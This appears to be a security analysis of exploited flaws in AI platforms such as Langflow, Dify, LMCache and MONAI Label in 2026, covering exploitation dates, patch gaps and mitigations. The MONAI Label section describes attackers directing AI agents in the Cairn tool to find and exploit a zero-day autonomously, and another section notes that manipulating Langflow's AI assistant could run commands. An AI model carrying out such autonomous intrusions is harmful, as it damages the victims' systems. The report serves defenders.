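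CVE-2026-9198 may also have been exploited soon after disclosure. According to a post collected on Intruder's page *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), it combines automatic login with a flaw in Langflow's code checker. IBM, which owns Langflow, published the checker flaw under a separate CVE number on 17 July. VulnCheck and CISA both listed CVE-2026-9198 as exploited 18 days later.

CVE-2026-5027, the last of the five, shows why a listing date can mislead.

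### Why observers give different dates

An attacker exploited CVE-2026-5027 on one of VulnCheck's decoys on 20 May. VulnCheck examined the decoy on 8 June and added the flaw to its catalogue that day, 19 days after the attack. For three of the flaws in the table (CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2025-34291 and CVE-2026-33497), the listing date is the earliest available, and the first attack may have come earlier.

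Observers also rely on different evidence. The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* (2026) describes CVE-2026-5027 as the third Langflow flaw that attackers used in 2026, but it was the fifth on VulnCheck's list.

The two dates given for the first attacks on CVE-2026-0770 are 133 days apart. VulnCheck listed the flaw in its catalogue on 14 February. *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution*, by the security company Resecurity, dates the first observed attack to 27 June. Resecurity cites more than 220 attempts from 64 addresses between then and CISA's listing on 21 July. Both dates could be right, since a few attempts in February would have been enough for VulnCheck to list the flaw, and the larger wave may have begun in June. The February date is the better estimate of when attacks started.

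For CVE-2025-34291, the interval between disclosure and reported attacks could be weeks or months, depending on which warning an operator used. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) announced on 29 May that the flaw was "now under active exploitation", 18 weeks after VulnCheck had listed it.

Two sources date exploitation of CVE-2026-0768 a day apart. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, records the first exploitation on 29 August. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reports more than 50 detections within a few hours on 30 August. Time zones may explain the difference.

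A more serious problem is telling which flaw an attacker has used. CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0768 and CVE-2026-0770 all involve the code checker, and attackers have been sending code to it since April 2025. *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that VulnCheck classed the late-August requests as the first use of CVE-2026-0768 and knew of no public exploit for it. The attackers may have written a new exploit or adapted one made for the older flaws. If they adapted one, the 232 days reflect how observers assign CVE numbers to similar attacks more than how long the flaw went unexploited.

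By Monday 31 August, VulnCheck had recorded 360 detections, all on decoys in the United Kingdom and mostly from addresses in Russia. The attackers looked for OpenAI and Amazon keys and for Langflow's administrator settings and secret key. They also checked whether they could use the server's login keys to get into other machines.

### When the fixes existed

Researchers at Trend Micro reported CVE-2026-0768 and CVE-2026-0769 on 18 July 2025 through the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that passes such findings to vendors. The programme asked Langflow for an update in September and for the fix in October, then announced in December that it would publish the findings. On 9 January 2026, 175 days after the report, it released *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) and a matching notice, *(0Day) Langflow eval_custom_component_code Eval Injection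 Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). Neither notice lists a fixed version, and their only advice is to restrict access to Langflow.

Later reports disagree about which versions were safe. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) says CVE-2026-0768 affects all versions up to 1.4.2, which suggests that 1.4.3 was safe. The CVE record names only 1.4.2, probably because the researchers tested that version. For the closely related CVE-2026-0770, GCVE (2026) lists the status of all other versions as unknown. Resecurity lists versions up to 1.7.3 as vulnerable and 1.10.1 onwards as fixed, but doesn't give the status of the releases in between.

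According to IBM's July record for the checker flaw, the checker ran code submitted by any logged-in user in every version up to 1.10.0. Langflow had required a login to use the checker since 1.3.0, but the automatic login setting logs in every visitor. A server with that setting was therefore probably open to strangers until its operator installed 1.10.1, despite what the reports about 1.4.2 or 1.7.3 implied.

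It is less clear when operators could install 1.10.1. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* states that no patch existed on 27 July. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) mentions security updates for CVE-2026-9198 on 6 August. The developers may have corrected the code before they released it, or AhnLab may have missed the release. *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Identifed in LangFlow*, from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), passes on Langflow's advice to install the latest version, which would have removed the flaw only once that version was 1.10.1 or newer.

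Operators who kept Langflow up to date were probably protected from CVE-2026-0768 at least three weeks before the August attacks, but that protection came about a year after the researchers reported the flaw. VulnCheck dates the first attack using CVE-2026-0770 to February, months before the fix.

Sources also disagree about how long CVE-2026-5027 took to fix. Tenable reported the flaw in January, and Langflow released the fix in version 1.9.0 in mid-April, about three months later. The Stack writes that the maintainers needed six months to acknowledge and fix it, which doesn't match those dates. The first attack on VulnCheck's decoy came five weeks after the release.

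An early announcement of a fix can also name the wrong version. For the March flaw, BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* recommended the development build 1.9.0.dev8 or later, but NVD lists that build as vulnerable.

### Five months between an advisory and the attacks

GitHub published its advisory for CVE-2026-33497 on 20 March, three days after its entry for the March flaw. Langflow shows profile pictures on its login page, so visitors can request them without signing in. Before version 1.7.1, Langflow did not check whether the requested file was in the picture folder. A visitor could therefore read any file that Langflow could open, including the secret key it uses to sign login tokens. An attacker with that key can create a valid administrator's token.

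Both advisories contained a working example of an attack. Attackers used one flaw within days, but nobody reported an attack on the other for 144 days. Publishing an example evidently makes an attack easier but doesn't guarantee that one will follow.

One likely reason for the difference is the age of the vulnerable versions. The March flaw affected the newest stable release. The fix in 1.7.1 must have been out for some time, because Langflow's *Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* (2026), a notice of 24 March about a different flaw, already mentions version 1.8.1. Attackers would therefore have found fewer vulnerable servers. They also had to use the stolen key to gain access, whereas the March flaw let them run code immediately.

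On 13 July, a template for CVE-2026-33497 was added to the official collection for nuclei, the scanner that attackers seem to have used in March. From then on, anyone could search for vulnerable servers without writing their own test. CrowdSec, which gathers reports of suspicious requests from its users' servers, released a detection rule on 3 August and recorded the first match on 19 August.

CrowdSec concludes that its rule was ready 16 days before attacks began, but VulnCheck's 11 August listing makes this doubtful. CrowdSec's network also had no specific rule for these requests during the first four and a half months, so the lack of reports from that period is weak evidence that nobody tried. The network also covers only a sample of servers, and 42% of the reporting machines are in France.

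The network recorded 457 matching reports in 12 days. Reports peaked at 127 on 28 August and fell to 17 two days later. Of the 251 source addresses that CrowdSec examined, 157 belonged to Amazon's data centres in Dublin, which suggests that the attempts came from rented machines and perhaps from a single operator. CrowdSec could not confirm that any attempt succeeded.

CrowdSec suspects that the attackers were collecting keys to use later. If so, further attacks could still follow even though traffic has dropped. An operator who upgraded in September would also have needed to replace the signing key.

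### Flowise after more than six months

Flowise operators also had months to patch before the first known attacks. When a user connected Flowise to an outside tool, the platform ran part of the connection settings as JavaScript, with full access to the server. This flaw, CVE-2025-59528, has a CVSS score of 10.0. An attacker needed an API token, which Flowise described as a low barrier. SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* reports that the developers fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6 in September 2025 and that VulnCheck saw the first attacks in April 2026.

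VulnCheck found between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise instances on the public internet but did not know how many ran a vulnerable version. Caitlin Condon, who leads the company's security research, said the number gave attackers plenty of targets. However, any operator who had installed a release since September was safe from this flaw.

### Why VulnCheck's median fell from 120 to 80 days

VulnCheck's figures for all kinds of software seem to show attackers getting faster. For the 495 flaws that joined its catalogue in the first half of 2026, 28 of them in AI systems, Garrity reports a median of 80 days from publication to the first evidence of exploitation. In 2025 the median was 120 days. A breakdown in the full study by Garrity shows where the change came from:

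| Time from publication to evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the attack came first | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

In both periods, about 38% of the flaws had evidence of exploitation within a month. The median fell because evidence took more than a year to appear for a smaller share of flaws, and between one month and one year for a larger share. This shift makes little difference to an operator who patches within two weeks, but it gives one who patches once a quarter more reason to worry.

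The number of flaws exploited soon after publication has also stayed flat. Garrity counts roughly 200 with evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Meanwhile, the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in half a year. New entries in VulnCheck's catalogue equalled 1.4% of the vulnerabilities published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Any one new flaw is therefore probably less likely to be exploited quickly, though defenders have many more to sort through.

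AI products do not stand out for how soon attackers target them either. Garrity names security tools, developer tools, device management platforms and desktop applications as the categories attackers reached fastest. But the AI group, with only 28 flaws, is too small for a precise comparison.

These figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used. They can show how soon those attacks followed disclosure, but not how likely attackers are to use a newly disclosed flaw, which an operator reading a new advisory also needs to know.

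### A study that found no change

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI tools that find vulnerabilities have already changed how quickly vendors fix flaws and attackers use them. The number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The time from publication to attack changed little, with a median between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% of the flaws were attacked on or before the day of publication.

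Most of the gap between Lbath and colleagues' median of two to five days and VulnCheck's 80 comes from which flaws each counted. Lbath and colleagues used CISA's catalogue and counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, so their median could not exceed 90 days. VulnCheck counted every flaw that entered its own larger catalogue in a given period, including flaws that were years old.

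Langflow's flaws illustrate what each rule leaves out. CISA listed CVE-2026-33017 five days after its record reached NVD, CVE-2026-55255 after 14 days and CVE-2025-3248 after 28, so all three meet the study's 90-day rule. CVE-2026-0770 does not, because CISA took 193 days to list it, and CISA had not listed CVE-2026-33497 by late August. The first three alone suggest that attackers reach Langflow's flaws within a month, but VulnCheck's list adds the slower cases.

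The 90-day limit makes the comparison between older and newer flaws fairer. A flaw from 2022 has had four years in which someone could attack it, while a flaw from July 2026 has had a few months. Without a limit, attacks on older flaws would seem slower because the late ones have had time to appear. The study also left out records with less than 104 days of follow-up. Its method is suited to testing whether attackers reach new flaws sooner than they used to. VulnCheck's median instead measures how old flaws are when someone first reports an attack on them.

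Attacks that come long after disclosure affect the two results differently. CVE-2026-0768 became public in January, and by early April it had passed the 90-day limit without a known attack, so the August attacks cannot change the study's median. VulnCheck will count them in its figures for the second half of 2026 as an interval of 232 days. If attackers keep returning to old flaws, VulnCheck's median could rise again even if they attack new flaws as quickly as before.

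The security company Mandiant uses a third measure, the mean time between a patch and the first known attack, which Lbath and colleagues compare with their own. Mandiant put it at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and 5 days for 2023. The estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days, meaning that attacks came before the patch on average. A few very early attacks can lower a mean sharply. If attackers used nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would be minus 7 days, but the median would still be 5.

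In the study's sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. That median covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so it excludes cases like the two Langflow flaws that the programme published without a fix after 175 days. The median rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that quarter had only 28 fixed cases.

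Lbath and colleagues suggest that attack times may have held steady either because defenders coped with the extra flaws or because attackers do not yet use AI tools widely enough for the catalogues to capture it. Demonstrations show that faster attacks are possible. In one, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model wrote browser exploits from public fixes within hours. So far, the records contain much better evidence that attackers sometimes strike within hours than that they usually do.

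The number of Langflow flaws under attack clearly rose in 2026. VulnCheck knew of one before that year and 12 more by the end of August. Some of the increase may come from closer observation, because VulnCheck set up its Langflow decoys only in 2026. But the decoys cannot explain all of it, since Sysdig and others recorded attacks independently.

### Two break-ins on VulnCheck's decoys

VulnCheck's decoys run real, vulnerable copies of Langflow, so they show what can happen on a server whose operator patches late. By August, attackers had successfully exploited three flaws on these decoys more than 15,000 times. The figure covers VulnCheck's own machines, although SecurityWeek describes them only as vulnerable Langflow instances. It doesn't measure how many attackers or real victims there were.

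On 20 May, an attacker entered a decoy server running Langflow 1.6.9 through CVE-2026-5027, a flaw that lets attackers write files anywhere on the server. Langflow had released the fix four weeks before the decoy went online. The attacker installed relay programs and SimpleHelp, a remote support product that provided a second way to control the machine, then stole credentials on 30 May. The decoy was still connected to the attacker's control server when VulnCheck's staff investigated on 8 June.

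Upgrading on 25 May would have fixed the original vulnerability five days before the theft, but the intruder could still have returned through SimpleHelp.

The attacker on the other decoy, who mined cryptocurrency, worked more slowly:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | The attacker enters through CVE-2025-3248 and leaves a marker file | 0 |
| 19 May | Installs a relay program | 27 |
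| 25 May | Opens a tunnel for network traffic | 33 |
| 29 May | Starts mining | 37 |
| 10 June | Switches off the audit log | 49 |
| 23 June | Enters again through CVE-2026-0769 | 62 |
| 24 June | Starts scanning for other targets | 63 |
| 25 June | Connects to another machine | 64 |

The first entry came 380 days after disclosure, through a flaw that Langflow had fixed in version 1.3.0. VulnCheck recorded only a marker file from that visit, so an upgrade in early May would still have removed the flaw before the relay, the tunnel and the miner were installed. The upgrade might not have stopped the second entry in June, because CVE-2026-0769 also affected later versions and the notice published in January listed no fix.

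VulnCheck attributes all these steps to one attacker. But the 27-day gap and the change of tools could also mean that several intruders found the same open server. In that case, patching after the first break-in would have kept the later intruders out.

An operator investigating this server at the end of June would have needed logs from more than nine weeks earlier to find the first break-in. The audit log would also have had a gap from 10 June, covering the second break-in and the connection to another machine, so a lack of suspicious entries for those two weeks would not have ruled out an attack.

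Attackers were still using CVE-2025-3248 in November 2026, 19 months after its disclosure. Posts collected by Intruder describe an address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign run by AI agents. VulnCheck saw the same address use the flaw on a Langflow decoy to look for AI providers' keys.

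## Autumn 2026: repeated flaws, safer defaults and flaws with no fix

By the time Langflow released version 1.13.0 on 22 October 2026, attackers had exploited at least 13 of its flaws. Six days later IBM, which owns Langflow, announced that the new release fixed two more critical flaws. Attackers could exploit either one without an account. Both had a CVSS score of 9.8 and affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. IBM listed 1.13.0 as the only fixed version and offered no workaround.

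### Two releases on the same day

The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) lists four Langflow flaws from IBM's bulletin:

| Flaw | Score | Account needed? | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Bypass the login |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Run code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes | Run commands through Langflow's AI assistant |
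| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Obtain poorly protected credentials |

IBM gave few details. One of the four flaws lets a stranger run code through the function that lists Langflow's tools for other AI programs over MCP, the standard also involved in LiteLLM's flaws. IBM calls another "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", meaning that an earlier fix left a gap.

Langflow also released version 1.12.8 on 22 October. Operators on the 1.12 line might well have preferred it because it was the smaller update, but it still had all four flaws. For the first six days, they had no bulletin to help them choose between the two releases. No later 1.12 release had appeared by 2 November, so operators on that line had to move to 1.13 to get the fixes. LiteLLM, by contrast, backported one of its fixes to seven release lines.

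By then, the hacking toolkit Metasploit included a module for the login bypass. The module connects to a Langflow server without credentials and retrieves a list of its tools, but does not run code. Its author lists versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected, a narrower range than IBM's, and tested the module on version 1.8.4 with automatic login on. IBM's range is the safer one for operators to rely on, because a test on one version does not show that other versions are unaffected.

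Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Langflow* that there were no known attacks as of 3 November, but still advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to treat the stored keys as stolen and replace them.

### Upgrading a server that never had a password

Langflow 1.13 turns automatic login off by default. Operators who have never had to sign in could get stuck at the login page if they upgrade unprepared. The account that owns their workflows has a password, but Langflow may have generated it without showing it to them.

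Langflow's *API keys and authentication* explains how to avoid this. Together with the backup advice from The Hacker News, the upgrade has five steps:

1. Back up the database, the configuration directory, the secret key and any uploaded files. Langflow encrypts stored credentials with the secret key, so a restored database is of limited use without it.
2. While still signed in, identify the current account and set a strong password on it through Langflow's programming interface. The usual password reset won't work because it asks for the old password.
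3. Turn automatic login off in the settings, and enter the existing account's username and new password. Langflow won't start without a password in the settings, but this entry does not change the account's actual password, which is why step 2 has to come first.
4. Install the new version, keeping the same database and configuration directory.
5. Sign in from a fresh browser session and check that the workflows are there.

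Creating a new administrator account is no substitute for step 2, because the workflows still belong to the old account.

Operators who skipped the preparation can still recover by backing up their data, turning automatic login back on, setting a password on the old account and turning automatic login off again. Every visitor is an administrator while automatic login is on, so Langflow tells operators to allow only trusted local access until they finish. They should not delete and reinstall Langflow, because that can permanently remove their workflows.

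So the safer default made an urgent update riskier for operators who had relied on the old default. A backport to the 1.12 line would have let them fix the flaws first and prepare the new login later.

### What automatic login made possible

Before version 1.13, anyone who could reach a new Langflow server could become its administrator. According to IBM's bulletin on CVE-2026-9103, a visitor could request an administrator's token, valid for 365 days, without credentials. Langflow also accepted requests from any website by default. A malicious page open in an employee's browser might therefore have collected a token from a server behind a firewall, much as a web page could reach Ray on a developer's computer.

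Automatic login also made other flaws more dangerous. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0770* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the CVE record, describes a flaw in the code checker as needing no authentication. The checker already required a login, so automatic login probably explains that description.

Turning automatic login off stops attacks in which a stranger first becomes administrator. It does not stop attacks on functions that are open to people without accounts:

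| What a stranger does | Does turning automatic login off stop it? |
|---|---|
| Requests an administrator's token (CVE-2026-9103) | Yes |
| Sends code to the checker in versions 1.3.0 to 1.10.0 | Probably |
| Creates a public workflow and attacks through it (CVE-2026-33017) | Yes |
| Attacks through a workflow that its owner made public (CVE-2026-33017) | No |
| Reads the signing key through the function for downloading profile pictures (CVE-2026-33497) | No |
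| Bypasses the login (CVE-2026-93680) | IBM's bulletin does not make this clear |

If an existing server's configuration explicitly turns on automatic login, that setting overrides the new default and the server stays open after the upgrade. Operators therefore need to check the setting as well as the version number.

Turning the setting off also doesn't cancel tokens and API keys that Langflow has already issued. An attacker who collected a year-long token in June 2026 might still be able to use it in May 2027. Operators can delete old API keys in Langflow's settings. If the server signs its login tokens with Langflow's secret key, replacing that key should invalidate the old tokens. Langflow provides a script that re-encrypts the stored credentials.

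Some operators had turned automatic login off long before and were still vulnerable. Horizon3.ai's notice *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* describes an administrator account that versions up to 1.10.1 created with the username and password "langflow". Langflow was supposed to remove this account when the operator turned automatic login off, but left it in place if anyone had already used it. Anyone who knew the default password could then sign in as administrator. Current versions will not start with that password.

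When automatic login is off, strangers can register an account by default, but it stays inactive until an administrator approves it. If the operator has turned off this approval step, any stranger can exploit the flaws that require an account. In the first 1.13 releases, operators could also set up webhooks, the addresses through which other programs start a workflow, to accept requests without a key. Version 1.13.2 always requires a key, which is one reason to install it instead of 1.13.0.

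### How a known flaw leads to others

In May 2026, Dong and colleagues tested whether a published flaw in one AI project can help find similar flaws in others. They first collected 688 projects from GitHub, 373 of them for coordinating AI agents, to see how much the projects had in common. They then compared seven frameworks for training models more closely. The median similarity between the frameworks' descriptions was 0.88, where 1 means identical. Similar descriptions are weak evidence of similar code, so the researchers also counted how many of 12 technical features each pair shared.

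They then grouped published flaws by the function affected and the type of mistake. The largest group contained 16 flaws, in four projects, that let an attacker use up a model server's resources. The most widespread mistake, found in seven projects, let attackers make the server fetch a web address of their choice.

One pair of flaws shows why ordinary code comparison can miss such variants. LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift both let users choose an adapter, a small add-on to a model, on a web page. Both load the adapter with a function that can run code hidden in its file. LLaMA-Factory calls this function directly, but ms-swift builds a command that starts another program, which calls the function. A tool that only follows function calls would stop at the command and miss the link to the unsafe function.

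The researchers' tool, InfraScope, uses three AI agents. One works out how the known flaw operates and divides the new project into parts by function. A second inspects the parts most likely to contain the same mistake, and a third tries to demonstrate each suspected flaw. Given eight known flaws and 20 projects, InfraScope reported 31 suspected flaws, 24 of which were real. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found about one more but processed over seven times as much text.

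These results show that such a search can be productive, but not what proportion of flaws have variants elsewhere, because the researchers chose the eight starting flaws.

Variants also occur within a single project. Dong and colleagues mention more than 17 versions of one database flaw in different parts of the agent software LlamaIndex. Langflow's record looks much the same:

| Part of Langflow | Earlier flaw | Fixed in | Later flaw | Fixed in |
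|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code checker | CVE-2025-3248 | 1.3.0 | CVE-2026-7873 | 1.10.1 |
| Public workflows | CVE-2026-33017 | 1.9.0 | CVE-2026-48519 | 1.9.2 |
| AI assistant | CVE-2026-33873 | 1.9.0 | CVE-2026-110193 | 1.13.0 |

### Why Langflow's fixes left gaps

The first fix for the code checker changed who could use it, but the checker still ran the code it was supposed to check. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-7873)* lists versions up to 1.10.0 as vulnerable to the later flaw, so the weakness remained for more than a year after the first fix.

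Langflow's AI assistant had the same mistake. It writes Python components on request, and Langflow then checks them. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873*, this check also ran the code, so an attacker who could influence what the model wrote could run commands on the server. After the 2025 flaw, a developer who searched for other checks that run code might have found this one.

After Langflow fixed the March flaw, visitors to public workflows could still submit their own Python code, as Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519* explains. In August, IBM disclosed a similar problem in a newer feature that lets AI agents contact one another. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) notes that strangers could run code if the operator had turned the feature on and published an agent that required no login.

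In other cases, Langflow's developers had listed what to forbid and missed something. When Langflow starts outside tools for MCP connections, it blocks a list of settings. The list omitted three dangerous settings, and OSV's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) gives the resulting flaw a score of 9.8. LiteLLM had a related problem in its MCP function. A list of permitted settings would be safer, because a setting the developers overlooked would be blocked instead of letting an attacker in.

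Langflow also enforced some rules in one place but not in another. An operator could allow only administrators to write custom code. The function for adding components enforced this restriction, but IBM found that the function for building workflows did not, so an ordinary user could put custom code in a workflow. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on code-execution policy describes another component that lacked the safeguard used in similar ones.

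A single check that every Langflow function had to pass immediately before running any code would have prevented several of these flaws. Public workflows make such a check difficult because Langflow has to run the owner's code for visitors but reject code that visitors supply. The administrator-only default in version 1.13.2 should help, provided every function applies it.

The list is probably long partly because people are searching for flaws more thoroughly. On 29 October alone, IBM published records for 29 other Langflow flaws. Even so, an operator who turns off an unused feature that has needed several emergency fixes removes its known flaws and possibly others not yet found.

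### Dify

The other platforms had similar flaws. CVE-2026-41948, a path traversal flaw in Dify, became public on 18 May 2026. Dify passes some requests to an internal service that runs plugins, and a user could alter part of a request's address to reach functions meant only for Dify. The same type of mistake exposed Langflow's signing key.

The flaw matters most on servers that several customers share. An attacker needed an account and the victim's customer identifier to affect that customer's area. According to the CVE record, as copied by Croatia's national CERT, anyone could register on Dify's cloud service for free, so the account requirement gave little protection there. On a server used by a single team, only that team's members could exploit the flaw.

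SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* reports that Dify fixed the flaw in version 1.14.2, along with three others that the security company Zafran had found. One of these let an attacker copy every message sent through another customer's public application. Zafran also found that for about a year and a half, until December 2025, Dify had used a PDF program with a flaw that had been public since June 2024. As with React, operators had to wait for Dify's developers to replace the program.

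### LMCache

LMCache had no fixed version available when the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192 on 7 October. LMCache speeds up language model servers by storing earlier work for reuse, and it can run as a separate server shared by several machines. This server accepts messages without a login and decodes some of them with pickle, a Python format that can run code during decoding. The 2025 flaw in LLaMA-Factory similarly came from loading files that could contain code.

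LMCache's default setting protects many operators. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the server accepts connections only from its own machine unless the operator changes this. But LMCache's example Kubernetes setup makes the server listen on every network interface, so anyone who copied it lost that protection. Ray's Kubernetes guide had created a similar risk.

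The flaw affects version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, and later versions. On 7 October 2026, the newest stable release (0.5.5), the test versions of 0.5.6 and the development code were still vulnerable. LMCache had not published an advisory, and JFrog did not explain how to tell whether someone had already attacked a server. Operators should therefore look for this CVE number in a newer release's notes before assuming that the release contains the fix.

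### MONAI Label and the attackers' AI agents

Researchers use the MONAI Label server to mark up medical scans for training AI models. In September 2026, attackers used AI agents to find a previously unknown flaw in it and break into a university's server. The developers released a fix in late November.

Amazon's security researchers learned of the attack because the attackers had left their control server open to the internet. The server ran Cairn, an open-source program in which AI agents test systems for weaknesses, and it contained the attackers' instructions and the agents' history. In *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, Greig (2026) reports that the attackers supplied server addresses and told the agents to "obtain shell access", and that the agents planned each step themselves.

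Most of what the agents tried did not work. One attempt took 148 actions over 16 hours and failed. In another, the agents spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 username and password combinations.

The agents succeeded against MONAI Label, which requires no login by default. When a user uploaded an image, the server used the name in the request to decide where to save it, but did not check that the location was inside the image folder, so an attacker could write files elsewhere. The agents went from exploring the server's functions to writing a file in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they planted a file that Python runs at startup and used a training function to start Python, which gave them full administrator rights. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, points out that a headline wrongly applied the 11-minute figure to gaining these rights.

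The developers then fixed the code long before operators could install a new version:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–10 September | The agents attack universities in East Asia |
| 19 October | The developers add the fix to the public code |
| 18 November | The project publishes its advisory |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its findings |
| 22 November | Version 0.8.6 contains the fix |
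| 23 November | CISA lists the flaw, with a deadline of 26 November |
| 25 November | Version 0.8.8 fixes two more critical flaws |

Even an operator who installed every release immediately would have been vulnerable for at least 73 days after the attack. For 34 of those days, anyone could read the fix in the public code and work out the flaw, but the newest release, 0.8.5, dated from 2024. Some operators could have built the corrected version themselves, but they had no advisory for most of that time, so few would have known they needed to.

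Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) notes that version 0.8.6 also fixed a second way to write files outside the permitted folders. Federal agencies that installed that version on 23 November met CISA's deadline for the listed flaw, but needed another update two days later.

### Protecting a server without a patch

Restricting network access is usually the quickest measure. A firewall around MONAI Label would have stopped attackers who came straight from the internet, but not in one later session, when the attackers gave the agents a tunnel into a second university's network. Amazon suspects a break-in there too but has not confirmed it. For LMCache, JFrog recommends keeping the server on its own machine or a trusted network, since any machine that can still connect can run code.

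Operators can also put a login in front of the service. For a web application such as Langflow, they can use a reverse proxy, a program that receives every request and passes on only those from people who have signed in. MONAI Label has its own login, which operators could turn on. This would have kept out strangers, and the agents might not have got past it, given their 30,000 failed guesses on another server. But anyone with an ordinary account for marking up images could still have exploited the flaw. A web proxy would not work for LMCache's internal messages, so operators would need something like a VPN, which requires a login before a machine can join the network.

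Request filtering blocks requests that look like a known attack. SecurityWeek relays advice to use it against the Dify flaw even after updating. A filter could reject Dify requests whose addresses contain the sequences used to leave a customer's area, and a similar rule could have protected MONAI Label's uploads. But the operator has to know about the flaw first, so no specific rule could have stopped the September attack. Filters can also miss a request written in an unexpected way, as Langflow's list missed three settings.

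The service should run under an account that can write only to the folders it needs, which limits the damage after an attacker gets in. If MONAI Label had been unable to change Python's startup files, the agents' route to administrator rights would have failed, though they could still have damaged images and labels. LMCache's official container images run the server with full administrator rights, so an attacker who takes over the server gets those rights inside the container. Limited privileges offer less protection for the keys in Langflow or LiteLLM, because the platform needs to read them to work.

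Shutting the server down stops further attacks on it, but it also stops everyone's work. This may be acceptable for a research group that can postpone marking up scans for a few days, but less so for a company whose customers use the service. A shutdown doesn't cancel keys that an attacker has already copied.

| Measure | Dify | LMCache | MONAI Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the network | Protects a private server; impractical for a public cloud service | Stops machines outside the permitted network | Stops attacks straight from the internet |
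| Add a login | Little help if anyone can register | A VPN can keep out strangers | Stops strangers, but not people with accounts |
| Filter requests | Can block the known attack | Ordinary web filters don't apply | Can block the attack once the flaw is known |
| Limit privileges | Little help, because the attacker uses Dify's own access | Attacker's code runs without administrator rights | Could have blocked the route to administrator rights |
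| Shut down | Stops further attacks | Stops further attacks | Stops further attacks |

### Safer defaults or faster patching?

The MONAI Label attack is strong evidence for putting safe defaults and isolation first. No patch existed when the agents found the flaw, so patching faster could not have helped. Requiring a login by default would have made the attack much harder on every server, including those whose operators never read advisories, and would also have protected against flaws nobody had found yet. Anyscale had similarly argued for isolating Ray, but left this to operators, many of whom did not do it.

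Langflow shows the limits of this argument. The code that enforces the login can have flaws, such as CVE-2026-93680, and only an update fixes those. A login also doesn't stop attackers who already have an account or who exploit flaws in workflows that have to be public. Even the safer default reached existing servers through an update, and only if the operator had not explicitly chosen the old setting.

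How quickly a server needs patching therefore depends on who can reach it. A public chatbot built with Langflow must be open to strangers, so its operator needs to install critical fixes within hours or take it offline. If only a few colleagues can reach a Langflow server, and it has a working login and few privileges, its operator can usually wait for a tested update. MONAI Label is in this second group because, according to its instructions, it shouldn't be put on the internet. For operators who followed that advice and turned on the login, updating to 0.8.6 and then to 0.8.8 three days later was much less urgent.
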